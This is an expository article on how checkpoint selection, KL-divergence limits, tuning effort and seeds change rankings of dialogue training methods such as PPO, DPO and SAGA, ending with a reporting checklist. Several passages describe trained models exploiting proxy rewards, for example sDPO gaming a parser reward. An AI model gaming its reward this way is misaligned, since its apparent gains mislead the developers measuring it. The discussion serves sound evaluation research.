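Two research groups can compare the same two methods on the same data and disagree about which is better because they keep different checkpoints. In the invented example below, the original model has a held-out perplexity of 12.0 and the drift limit is 13.2, or 10% higher. People rated each checkpoint's replies from 1 to 5, and nobody used those ratings for training or selection.

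| Checkpoint | Held-out perplexity | Reward | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12.2 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| A2 | 12.6 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| A3 | 13.1 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| A4 | 14.5 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| B1 | 12.5 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| B2 | 13.4 | 0.63 | 3.7 |
| B3 | 15.0 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| B4 | 19.0 | 0.74 | 2.9 |

Reward-based selection keeps A4 and B4, so method B wins by 0.74 to 0.64. Drift-based stopping keeps A3 and B1, so method A wins by 0.62 to 0.54. Using a different rule for each method can produce either winner. Stopping A by drift and selecting B by reward makes B win by 0.74 to 0.62, while swapping the rules makes A win by 0.64 to 0.54.

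People rated B2 highest, but neither rule selects it because its perplexity is just over the limit and two later checkpoints have higher rewards. Having people rate only the selected checkpoints would not reveal this, because A's checkpoint gets the higher rating under both rules (3.5 to 2.9 and 3.6 to 3.4). The difference between B2 and A3 is also small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, each checkpoint would need about 800 ratings for a gap of 0.1 to be twice its standard error.

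The choice of limit matters too. Suppose the rule keeps the highest reward within a perplexity limit.

| Perplexity limit | Best reward, method A | Best reward, method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.52 | 0.54 | B |
| 13.2 | 0.62 | 0.54 | A |
| 13.5 | 0.62 | 0.63 | B |
| 14.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | A |
| 15.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | B |

A researcher who set the limit after seeing these results could make either method win.

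### How comparisons become unfair

The unfairness is often unintentional. Researchers watch their new method closely and keep its best checkpoint, but run the baseline for a default number of steps and keep the last checkpoint. Any difference in the results then reflects the selection rules as well as the methods.

Trying more training settings for one method than for another has a similar effect, because the best of several scores is partly luck for settings as well as for checkpoints. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance makes their results vary from setting to setting with a standard deviation of one point. If one method gets 20 attempts and the other gets four, the first method's best score will be about 0.8 points higher on average. If some settings really are better than others, extra attempts also find better models, but part of the method's lead then comes from the extra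 search. When scores are close, even one setting can change the ranking. On one dataset, a stronger KL penalty would have reversed the order of Sodhi and colleagues' PPO baseline and the supervised model.

A judge that shares the training reward's errors favours whichever method exploits them most. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed P3O, which samples two replies to each prompt and learns from the difference between their rewards. They compared it with PPO and with an online version of DPO, in which the model writes new pairs of replies and a reward model picks the better one. They kept the checkpoint with the highest reward for each method.

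In conversations with an assistant, online DPO had a slightly higher average reward than P3O and a much higher KL divergence. Online DPO won 49.5% of direct comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged the replies, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward model's win rates need adjusting for KL divergence before they match GPT-4's. Confirming a four-point difference takes a large test, since with 300 comparisons each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points.

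### A PPO baseline with a tight KL target

A baseline can also lose because its developers allowed it less drift. In *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help customers find and book trains, hotels and restaurants by calling the right software functions with the right details. In their method, JOSH, the model tries several replies at each turn with a simulated customer, and the search continues from whichever reply leads to a correct call. One version trains the model to imitate the successful replies. Another uses an algorithm called KTO, which also makes the unsuccessful replies less likely.

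| Model | Average share of required calls made | Conversations with every required call |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 34% |
| PPO | 0.69 | 45% |
| JOSH, imitation | 0.74 | 50% |
| JOSH, KTO | 0.79 | 59% |

The PPO run had a KL target of 0.05, a starting penalty strength of 0.1 and early stopping. Lattimer and colleagues do not give the target's unit, and its effect depends on the unit. Neither JOSH version had a KL target, although KTO's loss compares the model with the original model.

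Suppose first that 0.05 nats was a limit for a whole conversation. The KL divergence between two models' conversations cannot be smaller than the divergence between their success rates. If the original model succeeds 34% of the time and the trained model succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{KL} \ge p \ln\frac{p}{0.34} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.66}.$$

The right side reaches 0.05 when $p$ is about 0.49. Under this reading, no algorithm could have exceeded a 49% success rate without breaking the limit, but the KTO model reached 59%. If the limit applied to each reply instead, a conversation with ten replies would have a total limit of 0.5 nats, and the maximum success rate would be just over 82%, far above any of these results.

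A third possibility is that the KL target limited how far the model could move from the version that wrote the current batch of replies, as it does in some PPO software. A value of 0.05 is ordinary for that purpose and would not cap total drift. Measuring the KL divergence of all four models would show whether the target had held PPO back.

PPO was also at a disadvantage because the model wrote its replies under a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, but its updates used a 651-token version to save memory. Each update therefore calculated the probabilities of the replies in a different context from the one that produced them. Lattimer and colleagues did work on the PPO baseline, though. It collapsed under several reward schemes before they found that a small extra reward for correct formatting kept it stable. They do not say how they chose the final checkpoint for either method.

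With 450 test conversations, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is about 3.3 points. The KTO model's 14-point lead over PPO is too large to be due to chance in which conversations were tested, but the imitation model's 5-point lead might be. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this KTO model beat this PPO model, but much weaker evidence that JOSH beats a PPO run with an equally loose drift limit.

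### One rule for every method, or both rules for each

The easiest remedy is to write down one selection rule before seeing any results and apply it to every method. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* takes this approach, matching training budgets, decoding settings and checkpoint-selection protocols across all the methods it trained on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A shared rule can still suit one method better than another. In the invented example, applying a limit of 13.2 to both methods is consistent but leaves B with its first checkpoint.

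*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. The paper compares methods for training image classifiers to work on unfamiliar kinds of images. When all the methods were tuned carefully and used the same selection rules, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised algorithms. For dialogue, the paper's principle would require anyone who proposes a training method to explain how to choose its checkpoint using only information that a developer would have before testing.

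Comparing methods under a shared selection rule isolates the effect of the training algorithm, while letting each method use its own rule compares combinations of algorithm and rule. A researcher who introduces a new algorithm together with a new selection rule should also apply that rule to the baseline. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from selection. In the example, switching from drift-based stopping to reward-based selection is enough to raise A's reward from 0.62 to 0.64.

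Reporting results under both rules takes little extra work if the checkpoints already exist, though it can double the number of models that people have to rate. If the same method wins under both, readers can be more confident in the ranking. If the winner changes, as it does in the example, readers can decide how much drift to accept.

### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

Another option is to compare the methods' rewards at the same distance from the original model:

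1. Fix one or more KL levels before looking at the rewards.
2. Measure every checkpoint on the same prompts, with the same estimator and sampling settings.
3. For each method, take the checkpoint closest to each level.
4. Compare rewards and human ratings at that level.

This requires closely spaced checkpoints. In a run without a penalty, checkpoints saved at regular intervals get further apart in KL. If the first is at 1 nat, the next three are at about 4, 9 and 16. A method with no checkpoint near the chosen KL needs another run or an estimate from the checkpoints on either side.

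Researchers can also fix the reward and compare the drift. When Wu and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, online DPO had a KL divergence 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. This comparison is useful to developers who need a certain success rate and want to change the model as little as possible to reach it.

### Plotting the whole reward–drift frontier

Comparing methods at a single KL level can favour one by accident, so some researchers compare them across a range of levels. They train each method several times with different penalty strengths, pool its checkpoints, and plot the highest reward within each KL limit. This curve is the method's frontier. One method clearly beats another if its frontier is higher at every limit. If the frontiers cross, each method is better at some KL limits.

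In their original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues compared frontiers using 22 training runs. The models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. PPO ran with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO with penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Other runs used unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of rejected text, and ordinary fine-tuning on preferred text. The researchers measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps until training converged.

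DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat PPO trained on the true reward, although Rafailov and colleagues had tuned PPO beyond the default settings. This is a strong result for that task, because the classifier defined success, so there was no proxy to exploit.

The DPO paper could not repeat its comparison for dialogue, where no true reward was available, so it used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The only PPO dialogue model it tested was a public one, which did not beat the base model without fine-tuning at any prompt or sampling temperature tried. The paper therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. This comparison is useful, but it does not show that DPO beats a well-tuned PPO dialogue model.

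Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about DPO. In their experiments, online DPO achieved higher reward than PPO but used KL divergence less efficiently, while P3O had a better frontier than either. Both this result and that of the film-review experiment can be right, because the tasks, rewards and versions of DPO differed. A frontier ranks methods for one task and one reward, and the ranking may not hold for other tasks or rewards.

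How researchers collect the points may also matter. Wu and colleagues plotted checkpoints saved every 500 updates. They suggest that DPO moves towards a good final model, but that its intermediate checkpoints are not all the best available at their level of drift. If so, DPO would look worse on a frontier made from intermediate checkpoints than on one made from finished runs. A fair plot uses the same kind of points for all methods.

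In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared finished runs. Their method, KLQ, trains a 1-billion-parameter model to estimate the value of each possible next token, with the KL penalty included in that value. They varied the penalty strength and compared the resulting models with PPO's on summaries and single replies in conversations. The two methods' frontiers of reward against KL divergence were very similar, but reward did not rise consistently with KL divergence, which suggests a lot of noise between runs.

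Yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's output at every penalty strength on both tasks. Outputs with similar reward and drift therefore differed in quality, at least according to this judge. Brown and colleagues used only 32 prompts per task, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The consistency across penalty strengths is more convincing than any single result, though the prompts were the same at every strength. Most training settings had been tuned for PPO, which makes KLQ's performance more impressive.

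Methods with similar reward and drift can still differ in quality, which is a serious objection to comparing them at equal KL. The best response is to add human ratings or an independent judge's scores. KL divergence still helps to explain a result, because it shows whether a method gained its extra reward by moving further from the original model.

Measuring a frontier takes a lot of compute. Two methods with four penalty strengths and three random seeds require 24 runs, and testing ten checkpoints per run on 200 prompts requires 48,000 replies. Selecting the checkpoints with the highest rewards also makes the frontier look better than it is, because some of them scored well by luck. Researchers can reduce this bias by using half of the prompts to find the best checkpoints and the other half to measure the rewards they plot.

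### Best-of-n sampling and the theoretical limit

A method can beat every competitor and still be far from the best possible trade-off. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe how to estimate the highest reward that any model could earn at a given KL divergence. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

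$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that $\ln(\pi^*/\rho) = r/\beta - \ln Z$. Averaging this equation over the ideal model's replies, then over the original model's, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] = \beta\left(\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \rho) + \text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi^*)\right).$$

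The greatest possible gain in reward is thus the penalty strength times the sum of the two KL divergences. A developer can estimate it without training anything:

1. Sample many replies to each prompt from the original model and score them.
2. Choose a value of $\beta$ and give each reply a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$.
3. Calculate the weighted average reward, which estimates the ideal model's reward.
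4. Divide that average by $\beta$ and subtract the logarithm of the mean weight. The result estimates the ideal model's KL divergence from the original.
5. Repeat with other values of $\beta$ to trace the limit.

Suppose the original model succeeds on 20% of its replies, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $\beta = 0.5$, a successful reply has a weight of $e^2$, or 7.39, and a failed one has a weight of 1. The mean weight is 2.28, the weighted average reward is 0.65, and the KL divergence is 0.65/0.5 − ln 2.28, or about 0.47 nats. A trained model with a reward of 0.50 at the same divergence has gained 0.30 of a possible 0.45, or two-thirds.

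Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested PPO, GRPO and best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries and on prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Best-of-$n$ came close to the reward limit for every $n$ from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. A new training method may therefore beat PPO because PPO falls well short of the limit.

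Best-of-$n$ is a convenient baseline for comparison because it needs no further training of the dialogue model. Using it in a product takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write $n$ replies for every one it sends. Its range is also limited, because even at $n = 10{,}000$ the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, and many trained models drift further. The formula also overstates the divergence when replies tie. In the example above, best-of-4 succeeds 59% of the time, and its actual divergence is 0.36 nats if ties are broken at random, while the formula gives 0.64.

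The estimate of the theoretical limit has a similar restriction. With 1,000 sampled replies per prompt, the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however small $\beta$ becomes. The limit also applies to whichever reward the developer uses, so if that reward is a proxy, a method close to the limit may just be very efficient at exploiting the proxy's errors.

### A measure that played no part in training or selection

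Experiments on text continuation show how much an independent measure can change a ranking. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Most of the reward came from a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, and the rest from varied vocabulary. In each pass, the method generates several continuations of a sentence, pairs a high-scoring one with a lower-scoring one, and trains on the pairs with DPO.

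For Icelandic, they compared it with GRPO and with sDPO, a version of DPO that scores new text at every step. Both used the same parser as a reward. A third baseline applied DPO to a fixed set of correct and corrupted sentences. The table shows the share of continuations in which each parser found at least one valid sentence.

| Icelandic model | Parser used for the reward | Separate parser |
|---|---|---|
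| Original model | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 59.7% | 76.5% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4% | 72.0% |

sDPO was 23 points better than DPO on fixed pairs according to the training parser, but almost 5 points worse according to the separate parser. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that GRPO and sDPO had exploited the reward. This is plausible for sDPO, but the evidence for GRPO is weak because it was only 1 point below the original model on the separate parser. With 400 continuations per model, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 3 points.

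The separate parser was not fully independent for SAGA, because Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues used it to choose the number of passes and the minimum reward gap in each training pair. After a second pass, SAGA would have scored about the same as sDPO on this parser and below GRPO. SAGA also scored better on the training parser after one pass than after two, so reward-based selection would also have chosen one pass. Even so, using a measure to help select one method's model gives that method an advantage over baselines selected without it.

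Native speakers provided a better check. Excluding ties, they preferred SAGA's Icelandic text to the original model's in 80% of judgements. They did not compare it with text from GRPO or sDPO, so their ratings confirm that SAGA improved the model but don't show which training method was best.

When a language model replaces human raters, the choice of model can affect the result. On the same 25 pairs of Icelandic texts, Claude Fable 5 preferred SAGA in 83% of non-tied cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%. Researchers should name their judge before the comparison and, if possible, report results from a second. Human ratings cost more, but researchers can often afford a few hundred ratings of the finalists even when they can't afford to have every checkpoint rated.

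### Equal tuning effort and several seeds

To account for tuning, *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes that researchers estimate the best validation score they would expect after one attempt, two attempts and so on, instead of reporting only the best result. The paper identifies several published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with a larger or smaller tuning budget.

For example, suppose method X always earns a reward of 0.60. Method Y earns 0.70 with one setting in five and 0.55 with the others. After $n$ random attempts, Y's expected best reward is

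$$0.70 - 0.15 \times 0.8^n.$$

That is 0.58 after one attempt, 0.60 after two and 0.65 after five. X is the better choice if you can do only one run, and Y is better if you can do five. A results table with only the best run of each would show Y winning by 0.10, but not how many runs it took to get there.

Equal effort can mean trying the same number of settings for each method or giving each the same computing time. These differ when one method is slower, as PPO usually is because it keeps three or four models in memory. Researchers should say which they used, because matching the number of settings favours the slower method and matching computing time favours the faster one.

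Code quality also matters. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented more than 20 details they considered important for reproducing OpenAI's early work on summaries in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. One is how the code handles the token that marks the end of a reply. Many programs also use this token to fill empty space in a batch and then ignore it during training, so the model never learns to stop. A baseline with this fault might lose because it writes overlong replies, even if its algorithm is sound.

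Huang and colleagues avoided unequal tuning by using one learning rate for every stage of training and all three model sizes. They trained each size with four random seeds and included the failed runs in their analysis. Using a single setting saves compute and is easy to reproduce, but it may suit some models or methods better than others.

Running each method with several seeds also shows how much results vary by chance. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging four runs of each reduces the standard error to 1.4 points but takes four times as much compute.

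The Danish results for SAGA show how comparing against a single seed can mislead. After four passes, the full method averaged 96.9% over six seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and compared the results with a single run of the full method that had scored 99.5%. Removing a preliminary stage of supervised training gave 96.0%, and removing the filter on training pairs gave 95.5%. These scores are 3.5 and 4.0 points below the single run, but only 0.9 and 1.4 points below the six-seed average, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between seeds.

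### Baselines without a comparable KL divergence

Some baselines involve no fine-tuning, such as a model with a rewritten prompt or a commercial model whose token probabilities are not available. A limit on KL divergence cannot apply to these baselines in the same way as it does to a fine-tuned model.

A developer with access to the weights can calculate the KL divergence between the model's replies with and without the new prompt, but the number does not have its usual meaning. Suppose the prompt asks for a greeting that the model would otherwise use in 1% of replies, and the model now always includes it. The divergence is then at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even though the weights are unchanged and no training has pushed the model towards a reward model's errors. It would therefore make little sense to exclude this baseline for drifting too far.

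Leaving out prompted baselines would be worse, because they can be very strong. In Lattimer and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini made every required call in 48% of conversations when prompted to plan in text before acting, and in 76% when using its built-in function calling. Training the text-planning version with JOSH raised its rate to between 72% and 74%, still below that of the untrained model with function calling. Prompts therefore need tuning effort too.

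It is sensible to leave the KL column blank for such systems and judge them on task success, human ratings and cost. Researchers can still measure these systems' response perplexity, but it is a poor guide to drift. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* handles a similar problem by separating its main results from its diagnostics. Its method explicitly decides whether to update its record of a user's preferences, but most baselines do not. The researchers infer equivalent decisions from the baselines' behaviour and use scores for these decisions only to study how the method works. The main results come from replies, robustness tests and human ratings, which apply to every system.

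### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares dialogue training methods should report:

- the rule for choosing checkpoints, whether the researchers fixed it in advance, and whether it applied to every method
- the number of checkpoints, settings and seeds they tried for each method, including failed runs
- the reward, KL divergence and held-out perplexity of each selected checkpoint, where these exist
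- the unit of KL divergence, the estimator, the prompts and the sampling settings
- results under both drift-based stopping and reward-based selection, or the whole reward–drift frontier
- a best-of-$n$ result from the same original model
- which data and judges influenced training or selection, and a result from an independent measure
- the variation between seeds and the standard error of the main difference
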